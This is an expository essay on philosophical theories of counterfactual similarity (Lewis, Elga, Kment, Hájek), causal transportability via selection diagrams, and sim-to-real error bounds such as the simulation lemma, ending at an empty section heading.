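Elga (2001), in *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence*, argues that the asymmetry of miracles does not exist. In his example, Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00, and by 8:05 it has cooked. Lewis would expect a world where she never cracks the egg, but which matches ours perfectly after 8:05, to need an enormous miracle, because the cooked egg, her memories and the light leaving her window would all have to be produced some other way. Elga argues that moving a few molecules is enough.

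His argument starts from the state of the world at 8:05 and runs the laws of physics backwards. The egg uncooks, and vibrations in the pan and waves in the air converge on it and throw it up into its shell. For this to happen, the molecules must be coordinated extraordinarily precisely. Only a tiny, scattered minority of the arrangements that would look the same to Gretta lead back to a whole egg, so shifting a few molecules in the pan slightly will spoil the coordination. The disturbance spreads from molecule to molecule, the waves never form, and the egg stays in the pan. As we run time further back, the egg cools and eventually rots.

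In this history, read forward in time, a rotten slime forms in the pan, slowly becomes fresher, and warms up until at 8:05 it looks like a newly cooked egg. The walls and furniture give off light that happens to carry images of Gretta cracking an egg. Then the small miracle moves a few molecules, and the world matches ours from then on.

This world and the one Lewis wanted to be closest, where a few neurons make Gretta put the egg back in the fridge, each contain one small miracle. This world shares our entire future and his shares our past, but his priorities give no reason to prefer his. Elga says the same thing happens with milk mixing into coffee, glasses shattering and balloons popping, so the problem isn't limited to unusual cases.

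The slime world is absurdly improbable, but improbability isn't among Lewis's criteria for ranking worlds. A defender of his account can add it, or can use the simpler rule that the closest worlds share our past. That rule has no drawback for someone asking what would have happened to a reservoir, but by adopting it Lewis would have given up his explanation of why the future depends on the present and the past does not.

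### Shared facts with shared explanations

Kment (2006), in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, finds a different fault. In his example, a sealed box contains three random devices. When someone presses a button, device A sends a signal at random to B or C, and whichever device receives it picks the winning ticket in a lottery. Nothing else enters the box, and only the result leaves it. On this occasion the signal goes to B, and ticket 17 wins.

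Lewis's priority on perfect match implies that ticket 17 would still have won if the signal had gone to C instead. A world where C also picks 17 matches ours perfectly everywhere outside the box from then on, while a world where C picks another number soon differs from ours in many places, so the first world is closer. But Kment and almost everyone he asked saw no reason to think that 17 would have won again.

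Now suppose you are watching the draw on television hundreds of miles away and have just turned down an offer of ticket 17. Most people Kment asked said that you would have won if you had bought it, so in this case they do hold the result of the draw fixed. Kment argues that the cases differ because your decision has no effect on how the result comes about, whereas sending the signal to C replaces the process that produces it. He concludes that a fact two worlds share makes them closer if and only if it has the same explanation in both.

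This principle handles Fine's objection without any special preference for perfect match. When the signal from Nixon's button fizzles, life in Moscow and London goes on as it did in our world, but partly because the signal fizzled. That isn't part of the explanation in our world, so the resemblance doesn't count. Kment doesn't discuss Gretta's egg, but the principle seems to deal with it too, because a cooked egg that began as slime has a different explanation from one that Gretta cracked.

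Kment's ranking puts sameness of laws first, then the avoidance of big miracles, then facts shared with our world that have the same explanations, and finally the avoidance of small miracles. Laws come first because they help to explain nearly everything. If a world had different laws, hardly any of the facts it shared with ours would have the same explanation. To keep the laws the same in a world with a small miracle, Kment allows laws to have exceptions, which many philosophers would not.

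Kment acknowledges cases that don't fit his principle. In one, a lottery organiser made an important call ten years ago on one of two identical phones. If she had used the other phone, today's draw would surely have come out the same, but its causal history would be slightly different. Kment tried counting only the factors that actively produce a fact, but this fails in other cases, so he left the principle as an approximation. The principle also relies on the notion of explanation, which is usually causal. Lewis could not have accepted that, because he wanted to define causation in terms of counterfactuals. This is less of a problem for people who only want to know which facts to hold fixed.

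### Clicks, atoms and chances

Hájek thinks repairs of this kind are a mistake because the whole approach confuses similarity with likelihood. In one of his examples, you arrive a minute early for an appointment after a long journey. The most similar way to get lost is to do so very briefly, so an intuitive ranking implies that if you had got lost, you would still have been on time. But if the route had one turning that was easy to miss, and missing it added an hour, you would probably have been late.

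Lewis's official priorities also give an implausible result. Hájek did not click his fingers at any time last year, which he takes to include the final midnight. If he had, the closest world would be one where he clicked at the stroke of midnight on New Year's Eve, because the later he clicks, the longer that world matches ours perfectly. The same reasoning applies to Barack Obama, Madonna and billions of others who did not click their fingers. Lewis's ranking therefore implies that if they had all clicked at some time last year, they would all have done so at the same moment.

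Radioactive decay brings this oddity into direct conflict with probability. A tritium atom did not decay last year. If it had, when would it have done so? Maximising perfect match again puts the decay at the last possible moment, so Lewis's ranking implies that the atom would certainly have decayed in the final second of the year. But that is the least likely second, because the probability of decay is highest at the start of the year and falls steadily afterwards. The difference is small, since tritium has a half-life of about 12.3 years. If an atom decays during a given year, the chance that it does so in the first second is about 1 in 31 million, and in the final second about 1 in 32 million.

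Lewis proposed his priorities for deterministic worlds and later extended them to worlds with chance. In a world with chance, every trace of Nixon's act might vanish by luck, with no law broken. Lewis therefore said that such remarkable coincidences, which he called quasi-miracles, also make a world less close. Hájek replies that this commits him to the gambler's fallacy. If 20 heads in a row would be a quasi-miracle and 19 would not, then a fair coin that had landed heads 19 times would have landed tails on the next toss, even though earlier tosses don't affect later ones.

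Other examples count against considering only the closest worlds, however we rank them. "If we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy" sounds false to nearly everyone Hájek asked. But if we could more easily be in Rome than in Baghdad, then in all the closest worlds where we are in either city, we are in Rome, and the sentence comes out true.

Hájek would replace similarity with conditional chance, the chance of C given A:

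$$\text{"if } A \text{ were true, } C \text{ would be true"} \iff ch_t(C \mid A) = 1.$$

The time $t$ is a fork, a moment shortly before A when things could still have gone either way. It must not be too close to A, or Nixon would have to lunge at the button. On this account, it is false that the atom would have decayed in the final second. Hájek can also say that the atom would more probably have decayed early in the year than late, which a list of closest worlds can't express.

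This view makes most everyday counterfactuals false. "If I had let go of the cup, it would have fallen" is false because there was a minute chance that a freak updraught would hold the cup up or that somebody would catch it. Hájek accepts this and says that such sentences are approximately true, in the way that France is approximately hexagonal. Hannes Leitgeb also bases counterfactuals on chances, and requires only that the chance be very high. But with any fixed threshold below 1, several counterfactuals can each be true while their conjunction is false. If the threshold is 0.99 and a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets, it is true of each ticket that it would have lost if the draw had taken place, but false that they would all have lost.

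### What a defender of closeness can say

As Hájek himself noticed, Lewis's comparison of the Nixon worlds showed that a large region of perfect match outweighs a small miracle, but not that more match is always better. The best reply to the finger-click objection is that a large region may be enough. In that case, all the worlds where Hájek clicks his fingers last year can tie, since they all share our history up to last January. A defender of Lewis would still have to explain how much match is enough, and the answer would probably vary with the supposition.

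A defender can also reply that Lewis never intended his 1979 priorities for chancy events. Schwarz (2009), in *Lewis on Counterfactuals, Similarity, and Morgenbesser's Coin*, complains that philosophers keep testing them on such events. This reply answers the tritium atom example but not the finger clicks, which don't require chance. The defence is also narrow, since Lewis himself believed that our world is chancy.

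Others drop the idea of likeness and keep only the ordering. Mandelkern (2019), in *Talking About Worlds*, follows Stalnaker in speaking of "closeness" and treats a conditional as a way to refer to a particular world, which context determines. Hájek accepts this as logic but objects that an unspecified ordering makes no predictions about any particular counterfactual. It therefore avoids the wrong result about the atom only by giving no result at all, which means it also fails to give the right one about Nixon.

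Kment's television viewer may be the defender's strongest evidence against Hájek. Just before the draw, ticket 17 had a small chance of winning, whether or not you bought it. So on Hájek's account, it is false, and not even approximately true, that you would have won if you had bought it. Most people Kment asked disagreed, but an informal poll is weak evidence. A commenter on Schwarz's post also reports that the intuition in a similar case fades once he reminds himself that he would have had an even chance of losing.

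Hájek's examples refute the rule that perfect match with our world should be as large as possible. They are a weaker objection to the general idea of closeness, but every repair relies on something other than resemblance: chance, explanation, the direction of time or the purpose of the conversation. Hájek expects that someone could define a "similarity" that mimics his account, but thinks it would be misleading to call it that.

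### A distance between histories

Lewis's ranking only puts worlds in order. Esteves (2025), in *A Logic of Stability*, assigns a number to how far apart they are, on the principle that worlds are more similar the longer they share a history. She represents a world as an endless sequence of ones and zeros, where each digit records whether a certain event happened. The distance between two worlds $x$ and $y$ is

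$$d(x, y) = \frac{1}{2^n},$$

where $n$ is the position of the first event on which they differ. Identical worlds are at distance 0. A later split means a larger $n$ and a smaller distance (one sentence in the paper has this backwards).

With three events there are eight worlds. The world (1, 1, 1) is at distance 1/8 from (1, 1, 0), 1/4 from (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0), and 1/2 from the four worlds that begin with 0. Esteves defines a statement as stable to degree $\varepsilon$ at a world if it is true in every world within distance $\varepsilon$. Suppose there is a thunderstorm in all four worlds that begin with 1, but it rains only in (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0). Then at (1, 1, 1), "there is a thunderstorm" is stable to degree 1/4 and "it is raining" only to degree 1/8.

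The measure is an ultrametric, which means that it satisfies a stricter rule than ordinary distance does:

$$d(x, z) \le \max\{d(x, y),\, d(y, z)\}.$$

Small steps therefore never add up to a large one. If each world in a chain is within 1/8 of the next, the first and last are within 1/8 of each other, however long the chain is. Esteves proves that the theorems of her logic are exactly the statements that hold in all spaces of this kind. She claims only that similarity based on when histories diverge works this way, not that every notion of similarity does.

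That notion has a serious drawback, because nothing after the first difference affects the distance. Suppose that the first event on the list is the dam keeper whistling on his way to work. A world where he doesn't whistle is at distance 1/2, whether every later event is the same as in ours or every later event is different. A world that matches ours for ten events and then loses the dam in a flood on the eleventh is at distance 1/2048, which makes it 1,024 times closer to ours than either world without the whistle.

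Lewis would at least have counted the whistle world's long agreement with ours in its favour. Esteves's measure also has the finger-click problem, because it always favours the latest possible divergence. If the sequence records whether a click happens, and one could happen on any day from now on but never does, then no world with a click is closest, because a world with a later click is always closer.

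### Closest is not the same as close

Even a flawless ranking of worlds would not show that a model built for our world works in another. The closest world where A is true is only closer than the others where A is true, and all of them may be far from ours. In the closest world where Nixon presses the nuclear button, the surface of the earth afterward is, in Lewis's words, "not even approximately similar" to ours. That world ranks closest because the others where Nixon presses the button do worse on Lewis's priorities for judging similarity. A forecast of the 1975 wheat harvest fitted to our world would be useless there.

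The reservoir is a smaller example of the same thing. With the level at 100, suppose the operator had released 5 units, leaving 95. In the closest world where this happens, the engineer's equation still holds and correctly gives 95.5 for the next day. Now suppose instead that a crew had widened the outlet, so that the reservoir lost a fifth of its water each day. The closest world where this happens has the same river, weather and town. The engineer's equation predicts that the level will stay at 100, but the level falls to 90, then 82, and eventually settles near 50. If the widening were the thirtieth event on Esteves's list, that world would be less than a billionth of a unit from ours.

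In both cases the engineer is considering the closest world in which her supposition is true. She can't tell from a ranking of worlds whether the supposition changes only the water level or also the rule for the next day. A causal model specifies this, since it replaces the ranking with interventions on particular equations.

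## When knowledge of causes carries over to a different world

The engineer's equation describes how the reservoir gains and loses water, so it stopped working when the crew widened the outlet. If the crew had painted the dam or built a road beside it, the equation would have worked as well as before. This suggests that two worlds are similar enough for a given question if they share the mechanisms the answer depends on, however much else differs. This test doesn't require ranking worlds by their overall similarity.

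Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, turned this test into a method. They imagined a researcher who has run an experiment in one population, the source, and wants to predict the effect of the same treatment in another, the target, where she can only observe people. They complained that earlier writers mostly listed threats to such transfers and rarely stated conditions that would justify one. They explained this by saying that citing threats looks prudent, while stating assumptions invites criticism.

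### Selection diagrams

The method starts from a causal diagram, a picture of a causal model. Each variable is a point, called a node, and an arrow runs from one variable to another if the first appears in the second's equation. In Pearl and Bareinboim's main example, researchers test a treatment in Los Angeles and want to use the results in New York. Age affects who seeks the treatment, and both age and the treatment affect the outcome. The diagram therefore has an arrow from age to treatment and arrows from both to the outcome.

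A selection diagram adds a node, S, that points to each variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. The mechanism includes the variable's equation and the distribution of any background factors that the model leaves out. New Yorkers in the example are older on average, so S points to age.

Leaving a selection node off a variable means assuming that its mechanism is the same in both places. No S points to recovery in this diagram, so the assumption is that people of the same age respond to the treatment in the same way in both cities. A researcher who is unsure has to add the node, because the rule covers any mechanism that *might* differ. If she adds one to every variable, she assumes that the cities have nothing in common, and she can't learn anything about New York from the Los Angeles trial.

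To find out whether a result transfers, she first deletes the arrows into treatment, because in an experiment the experimenter decides who gets it. She then traces every path from S to recovery and checks whether the variables she has measured block it. Age blocks the path that runs through it, because once she knows a patient's age, knowing the patient's city doesn't help her predict recovery.

A path on which two arrows meet head to head is instead blocked until someone measures the variable where they meet, or one of its effects. For example, we can't infer anything about one coin toss from another until we learn that at least one of them landed tails. After that, if the first landed heads, we know the second landed tails.

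If the measured variables block every path, the results for each group (here, each age group) carry over. Some differences don't matter. For example, if New Yorkers are more eager to seek treatment, S points to treatment, but the researcher can ignore this difference because she has already deleted the arrows into treatment.

### The transport formula

Let $P(y \mid do(x))$ be the probability of outcome $y$ if someone intervenes to set the treatment to $x$. An asterisk marks probabilities in the target, and $z$ stands for an age group. The derivation has three steps.

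The first uses only the rules of probability. The overall recovery rate is the average of the rates in each age group, weighted by the size of the group:

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P^*(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z \mid do(x)).$$

The second step assumes that the treatment doesn't change anyone's age group:

$$P^*(z \mid do(x)) = P^*(z).$$

The third assumes that age blocks every path from S to recovery, so that each age group responds in the same way in both cities:

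$$P^*(y \mid do(x), z) = P(y \mid do(x), z).$$

Putting these together gives the transport formula:

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z).$$

The first factor comes from the Los Angeles trial and the second from a New York census. The trial must also have included some people from every age group found in New York.

Suppose that 30 per cent of young people and 60 per cent of old people recover under treatment. Los Angeles is 70 per cent young, so its overall rate is

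$$0.7 \times 0.30 + 0.3 \times 0.60 = 0.39.$$

New York is 40 per cent young, so the formula gives

$$0.4 \times 0.30 + 0.6 \times 0.60 = 0.48.$$

Applying the overall Los Angeles figure to New York would give an estimate nine percentage points too low. The cities may also differ in other ways, as long as none of those differences affects how people of a given age respond.

### Why the data alone can't settle it

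The calculation depends on causal knowledge, though it looks like the routine reweighting that demographers have done for over a century. Pearl and Bareinboim show this with a second example, in which the researchers record people's language skills instead of their age. Language skill doesn't affect recovery, but it is correlated with age, which does.

Suppose that in Los Angeles all the old people and none of the young have a certain skill, and that under treatment 60 per cent of skilled people and 30 per cent of unskilled people recover. A survey finds that 60 per cent of New Yorkers have the skill. If that is because 60 per cent of them are old, reweighting the Los Angeles results by skill correctly gives 0.48 as the recovery rate under treatment in New York. If instead New York has the same ages as Los Angeles, but many of its young people learned the skill early, the correct rate is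 0.39, and reweighting still gives 0.48. The survey result is the same in both cases, so the researchers need to know why the cities differ in skill.

The formula changes again if the measured variable lies between the treatment and the outcome. Suppose a drug protects the heart partly by lowering cholesterol, and that 90 per cent of treated patients whose cholesterol falls stay healthy, compared with 70 per cent of the rest. If cholesterol falls in half of the treated patients in the source, 80 per cent stay healthy overall. If it falls in 80 per cent of those who take the drug in the target, the figure there is 86 per cent. The weights are now the results among people who take the drug:

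$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z \mid x).$$

This version assumes that no hidden factor affects both who takes the drug in the target and whose cholesterol falls. If health-conscious people eat better and are also more likely to take the drug, the 80 per cent is partly due to their diet.

### When no formula exists

Now suppose that recovery itself might work differently in New York, so an arrow runs directly from S to recovery. Half of New Yorkers already take the treatment, and 60 per cent of those recover. Wealth, which nobody has recorded, affects both who takes the treatment and who recovers.

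The New York data don't show how the other half would do under treatment, and the Los Angeles trial can't fill this gap, because people in New York may respond differently. If none of them would recover, treating everyone would give a recovery rate of 0.30, and if all of them would, the rate would be 0.80. Both possibilities fit the diagram and all the data, so no formula can give the answer. A researcher can prove that a transfer is impossible by finding two models that fit the same diagram and data but differ on the quantity she wants to know.

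If no hidden factor affected who took the treatment, the New York data would give the answer, 0.60, without any trial. Pearl and Bareinboim call this trivial transportability, because no result is carried over from one city to the other. They also developed a procedure for causal effects that is complete, meaning that it finds a formula whenever the diagram and the data allow one.

Even in the impossible case, the researcher knows the rate is between 0.30 and 0.80. Finding such limits is called partial transport, and it can be enough for a decision. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) uses data from other environments to bound the reward of each action an agent might take. If one action is sure to yield at least 60 and another can yield at most 55, the agent can discard the second without trying it.

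### Russian roulette and the form of an equation

Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues (2016), in *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects*, argue that selection diagrams are often too strict. Suppose a trial finds that homeopathy has no effect on heart disease, and the target population differs from the trial population in some unmeasured causes of heart disease, such as diet. The selection diagram then has a node with an open path to the outcome, so it doesn't support any prediction about the target population. Yet it seems reasonable to expect no effect there either.

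They suggest instead assuming that some measure of the treatment's effect is the same in both populations, at least among people who are alike in relevant ways. Researchers then need to account only for what changes the size of the effect, not for every cause of the outcome that differs. For example, codeine's side effects may differ between Norway and Japan because a gene that affects how people process the drug has different variants in the two countries. Researchers could compare Norwegians and Japanese who have the same variant.

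It is difficult to choose which measure of an effect to carry over to a different world. Cinelli and Pearl (2020), in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, discuss Huitfeldt's example of a trial of Russian roulette in Los Angeles. Of those assigned to play, 17.5 per cent die, compared with 1 per cent of the others. In New York, nobody plays and 5 per cent die over the same period. If everyone there played and the game added the same number of percentage points to the death rate as in Los Angeles, 21.5 per cent would die. If it multiplied the death rate by the same factor, 87.5 per cent would die, and if it multiplied the survival rate by the same factor, 20.8 per cent would.

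The last answer is right, because the revolver has six chambers and kills a sixth of the people who would otherwise have lived. Huitfeldt and colleagues give a general argument for using the ratio of survival rates in such cases. When a treatment can only cause deaths, the ratio of survival rates equals the share of would-be survivors who still survive. That share may depend on the treatment, such as the number of chambers, and not on the population's health. For treatments that can only prevent deaths, the same reasoning supports using the ratio of death rates.

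Cinelli and Pearl agree with the answer but think that causal models can explain it. A diagram with only the game, death and a selection node pointing to death rules out any transfer, and they say this is correct given how little the diagram contains. They add two causes of death, bad luck in the game ($B$) and poor health ($H$), and assume that the two are independent and that only health differs between the cities. This still isn't enough, because nobody has measured health. The missing piece is the form of the equation for death:

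$$Y = H \lor (X \land B).$$

In words, people die if their health kills them, or if they play and are unlucky. It follows that the game kills the same share of would-be survivors in both cities and never saves anyone. The Los Angeles trial gives that share as

$$\frac{0.175 - 0.01}{0.99} = \frac{1}{6},$$

so the death rate in New York would be

$$0.05 + \frac{1}{6} \times 0.95 \approx 0.208.$$

An ordinary selection diagram doesn't record the form of the equations, so it does miss transfers like this one. Pearl and Bareinboim had acknowledged in 2014 that their results were a worst case and that further assumptions could justify more transfers. But the survival ratio works only because of how the game kills people, and Cinelli and Pearl make this explicit in their model. Huitfeldt and colleagues also base their choice of measure on assumptions about mechanisms, so the two approaches are closer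 than the dispute suggests.

Suppose we drop the assumption that the game never saves anyone who would otherwise have died, but still assume that the shares it kills and saves are the same in both cities. The Los Angeles result then gives a range of 16.8 to 20.8 per cent for deaths in New York. If the game saves nobody, 20.8 per cent of New Yorkers would die. If it saves everyone who would otherwise have died, it must kill 17.7 per cent of the rest to produce the Los Angeles result, and 16.8 per cent of New Yorkers would die.

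A second trial can narrow this range to a single number. If 25 per cent of players and 10 per cent of non-players die in Chicago, both trials' results are possible only if the game kills one sixth of those who would otherwise have lived and saves none of those who would otherwise have died. A second trial can also refute the assumption that these shares are the same everywhere. If only 5 per cent of Chicago's non-players had died, the game would have to save −103 per cent of those who would otherwise have died, which is impossible.

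Cinelli and Pearl applied the method to trials of vitamin A for children. In Aceh, Indonesia, 99.2 per cent of treated children survived, compared with 98.9 per cent of untreated ones. In West Java, only 95.4 per cent of untreated children survived. Assuming that vitamin A kills no one and saves the same share of children who would otherwise die in both places, they predicted that 96.7 per cent of treated children in West Java would survive, and 96.8 per cent did. Adding Aceh's gain in percentage points to West Java's untreated rate would have given 95.7 per cent.

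This is encouraging, though the trials were decades old and their results were already known. Cinelli and Pearl also warn that the assumption fails where many children die of causes that vitamin A doesn't affect.

### Worlds with different wiring or different variables

A selection diagram assumes that both populations have the same variables and, in its basic form, the same arrows. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025) relaxes this assumption. In its simplest example, each variable is a digit from 0 to 9. In the source, $Y$ is $X_1 - X_2$ plus some noise, and in the target it is $X_3 - X_2$ plus the same kind of noise, with results wrapping around after 9. Earlier theory does not justify transfer here, because $Y$ has different causes in the two worlds. But the mechanism, noisy subtraction, is the same. Someone who knows this can learn the mechanism from the source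 and apply it to the target with $X_3$ in place of $X_1$, without any target data.

Mechanisms can also combine into something the source never contained. Suppose the source has three variables that give the larger of two numbers, the smaller, and the difference. The target computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which is the largest number that divides both. No single source mechanism does this, but together they can, by repeatedly subtracting the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. For example, 12 and 8 become 8 and 4, then 4 and 4, so the answer is 4.

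If nobody knows which mechanisms the worlds share, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's algorithm builds many candidate predictors from source data and picks the one that does best on a small sample from the target. This method, called few-shot transport, works quickly if a small combination of source mechanisms can reproduce the target, and slowly otherwise. Their theory assumes no hidden common causes, which would exclude many medical cases.

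Two models can also describe the same system in different variables. Causal abstraction is the study of maps between such models. A map is exact if intervening in the detailed model and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the simpler model.

Suppose our reservoir is really two basins that each lose a tenth of their water a day and together receive 10 units. The map adds the two levels. If a crew pumps the total down to 60, it will be 64 the next day whichever basin they pumped from, which matches the one-level equation. But if the second basin loses a fifth of its water a day, the next day's total could be anything from 58 to 64, depending on how the remaining water is split between the basins, so no rule that uses only the total can be exact.

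Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, treat transport between populations as the special case where both models have the same variables and differ only in certain known mechanisms. They look for a single map from the source's behaviour under every intervention to the target's. If such a map exists, every causal question transfers at once. Several questions may each transfer separately even if no single map covers them all.

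Where no exact map exists, the researchers use the best approximate one to calculate an interval for the answer. This works even when a selection diagram rules out an exact answer or when there are no data from the target. Anyone using the method has to decide how large a difference between the worlds to allow for. In tests on artificial data and one ecological dataset, the intervals contained the true answer, provided that this allowance was large enough.

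### Interventions and closest worlds

Causal models and closeness rankings are both ways to answer "what if" questions. David Galles and Judea Pearl linked them by proposing that a world is closer to ours if it takes fewer local interventions to turn one into the other. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, describe a more precise link. For any causal model without loops, worlds can be ranked so that the closest ones obey the model's equations and keep the variables from outside the model at their actual values. The ranking and the model then give the same answer for every counterfactual that sets particular variables to particular values.

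Causal models and closeness rankings can disagree about less specific suppositions. Suppose Bob is in a room with a ticking bomb, which he could defuse by entering a 100-digit code. He runs away and the bomb explodes. On the standard definition of causation in causal models, which Halpern developed with Pearl, his running away caused the explosion, because there is a code he could have entered that would have stopped it. On a closeness ranking, the answer depends on what Bob would have entered if he had stayed. If he doesn't know the code, the bomb also explodes in the closest world where he stays, so his running away is not a cause. Halpern and Pass think the second answer is more reasonable here, though perhaps not if the code has only one digit.

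Interventions and closeness rankings can also give different answers because of backtracking, which means changing the past to make room for a supposition. In Goodman's example, a careful person strikes a match only if it is wet, and the match is in fact dry. If the striking is treated as an intervention, the match stays dry and lights. On a closeness ranking, the closest world where the match is struck may be one where it was wet, so it doesn't light. The first answer is what would happen if somebody else grabbed the match and struck it. The second is more useful to someone who has just heard a match being struck and wonders whether it was wet or dry.

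In *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals*, Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe each world by a set of causal rules and a list of facts, and use these to rank worlds by how close they are to ours. World A is at least as close to ours as world B if A shares with our world every rule and every fact that B shares with it. The paper shows that this ranking is enough to define causation without interventions.

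The ranking needs no weights, unlike Tversky's formula, and no order of priority, unlike Lewis's. As a result, it often doesn't determine which of two worlds is closer. In the paper's example, pressing a certain key makes a video game character jump, but nobody presses it. In one of the closest worlds where somebody does press it, the rule holds and the character jumps. In another, the rule no longer holds and the character stands still, so one fewer fact differs from the actual world. We can therefore conclude only that the character *might* have jumped if somebody had pressed the key. To conclude that it *would* have jumped, we have to add the assumption that the rule stays the same. A missing selection node expresses this kind of assumption.

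### Does the diagram assume the answer?

To decide whether New York is similar enough to Los Angeles, a researcher using this method must first say whether New Yorkers respond to the treatment as people of the same age do in Los Angeles. The method therefore seems to assume the similarity she was asking about.

Pearl and Bareinboim concede that she needs this knowledge, and that it is more demanding than what she would need to draw a diagram of either city alone. They reply that nobody can justify a transfer without it, and that a diagram makes the assumptions explicit so others can dispute them.

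The reply is good because it replaces a vague claim with specific ones. Suppose a critic says that New York's air is dirtier and that dirty air slows recovery. The researcher can add air quality to the diagram, with an arrow to recovery and its own selection node. The diagram then shows that she must measure air quality in both cities, as well as age. If the critic had said only that the two cities were "not similar", she wouldn't have known what to measure.

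But an explicit assumption can still be false, and the diagram can't show whether it is. The Chicago trial shows that data can sometimes refute such an assumption, but only if someone runs a second experiment. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) describes a further problem that affects causal models in general. In an invented dialogue, Sofia believes that $A$ causes $B$ and predicts that intervening on $B$ will leave $A$ unchanged. Omar does something that sets $B$ to 5, and $A$ changes as well. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on $A$ too, and she accepts his experiment only when the result matches her prediction.

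Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if people decide in this way what counts as an intervention, every model that fits the ordinary observations passes every experimental test. Someone could similarly explain away a failed transfer by adding a selection node after seeing the result. The remedy is to decide beforehand which actions count as which interventions and where the selection nodes go. They suggest that experimental protocols often specify the interventions implicitly.

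Even an accurate diagram doesn't show how large a difference is, because a selection node marks only that two mechanisms may differ. A reservoir that loses 11 per cent of its water a day instead of 10 gets the same node as one that loses 50 per cent, even when the one-point difference is too small to affect the turbines.

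## Measuring similarity by the errors a model makes

To run her turbines, the engineer needs to know how wrong her forecast could be. She can therefore judge two worlds by the error that results when she uses a model of one to answer a question about the other. Worlds $M$ and $M'$ are similar enough for her purpose if

$$|Q_T(M) - Q_T(M')| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $Q_T(M)$ is the answer to her question in world $M$ over a time span $T$, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error she can tolerate. The question may be about a quantity, such as next Tuesday's water level, or about a policy, such as how much reward an operator earns by leaving the gate alone.

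This definition needs no feature weights, because the question determines how much each difference matters. It also doesn't require the worlds to have identical mechanisms. But small errors can add up along a chain of comparisons. If one reservoir stays within 1 unit of a second, and the second within 1 unit of a third, the first and third may be 2 units apart.

### Different worlds, similar results

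Engineers who train robots in simulation have to deal with two kinds of gap, which Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, define separately. The reality gap is how far the simulated and real environments differ. One part of it concerns what the robot perceives, and another concerns how the environment responds to its actions:

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{real}}\bigl[D\bigl(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\bigr)\bigr].$$

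Here $T$ is the transition function, $D$ is some measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and the average is over the states and actions that occur in the real environment. The performance gap is the difference between the total reward $J$ that one policy $\pi$ earns in each environment:

$$G_{\text{perf}} = |J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|.$$

Either gap can be large while the other is small. An operator who never touches the gate and earns 1 for each day the level is above 90 has a policy worth 20 in the original reservoir, starting at 100 with a discount factor of 0.95. In a reservoir that loses only 5 per cent a day, the level climbs towards 200, but the policy is still worth 20. A reservoir that loses 12 per cent is closer to the original after one day, differing by 2 units where the first differs by 5. But its level drops below 90 on the eighth day, so the policy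 is worth only 6.7. This performance gap would disappear if the operator earned 1 for each day the level was above 80, because the level never falls below 83.3.

The performance gap depends on the policy too. Suppose a bug in a simulator adds water whenever someone opens and shuts the gate very quickly. The bug doesn't affect an operator who leaves the gate alone, but a policy trained in that simulator may learn to open and shut it constantly. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies trained in simulation can exploit such errors.

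They also conclude that an exact replica of reality is neither achievable nor necessary. In one experiment they describe, a model that was most accurate near high-reward states led to better control than one equally accurate everywhere. Some questions can be answered with an even less accurate simulator. One that overstates every policy's success rate by 20 percentage points predicts poorly how often a robot will succeed, but it still ranks the policies correctly.

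### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits the performance gap using only the errors a model makes in single steps. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, give a version that separates differences in state from differences in law. If both worlds assign rewards in the same way, and each reward is between 0 and 1, then

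$$|J(\pi) - \hat{J}(\pi)| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_0 + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

$J$ is the policy's expected total reward in the target world, $\hat{J}$ is its expected total reward in the model, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The term $\varepsilon_0$ measures how much the starting states differ. The term $\varepsilon_T$ is the average one-step error over the states and actions the policy encounters in the model, so errors about an empty reservoir don't count if the policy never empties it there. Both are measured in total variation distance, which is 0 if the two worlds give every outcome the same probability and 1 if they have no possible outcome in common.

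The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the largest total anyone could earn, which is 20 when $\gamma$ is 0.95. A wrong start happens only once and can spoil that whole total, so $\varepsilon_0$ is multiplied by the factor once. A wrong step can happen at any time and spoil everything after it, so $\varepsilon_T$ is multiplied by the factor twice. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this as the error growing with the square of the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of future steps that matter.

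With identical starts and a one-step error of 0.01, the bound is 3.8 out of a possible 20 when $\gamma$ is 0.95. When $\gamma$ is 0.99, the bound is 99 out of a possible 100, so the engineer learns almost nothing from it.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace much of this looseness to double counting. The usual proof adds another 1 per cent of misplaced probability at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 100 per cent. They instead track how much the two worlds' predictions still overlap, which is at least $0.99^t$ after $t$ steps if the one-step error is at most 0.01 in every state. When $\gamma$ is 0.99, this lowers the bound from 99 to 49.7.

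No better bound is possible without further assumptions. In Lobel and Parr's example, the agent in the target stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, while in the model it has a 1 per cent chance at each step of falling into a state with no reward and no exit. The two values differ by exactly 49.7. Lobel and Parr also show that the best policy for the model, when used in the target, falls short of the target's best policy by at most twice the bound.

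### Errors that fade and errors that last

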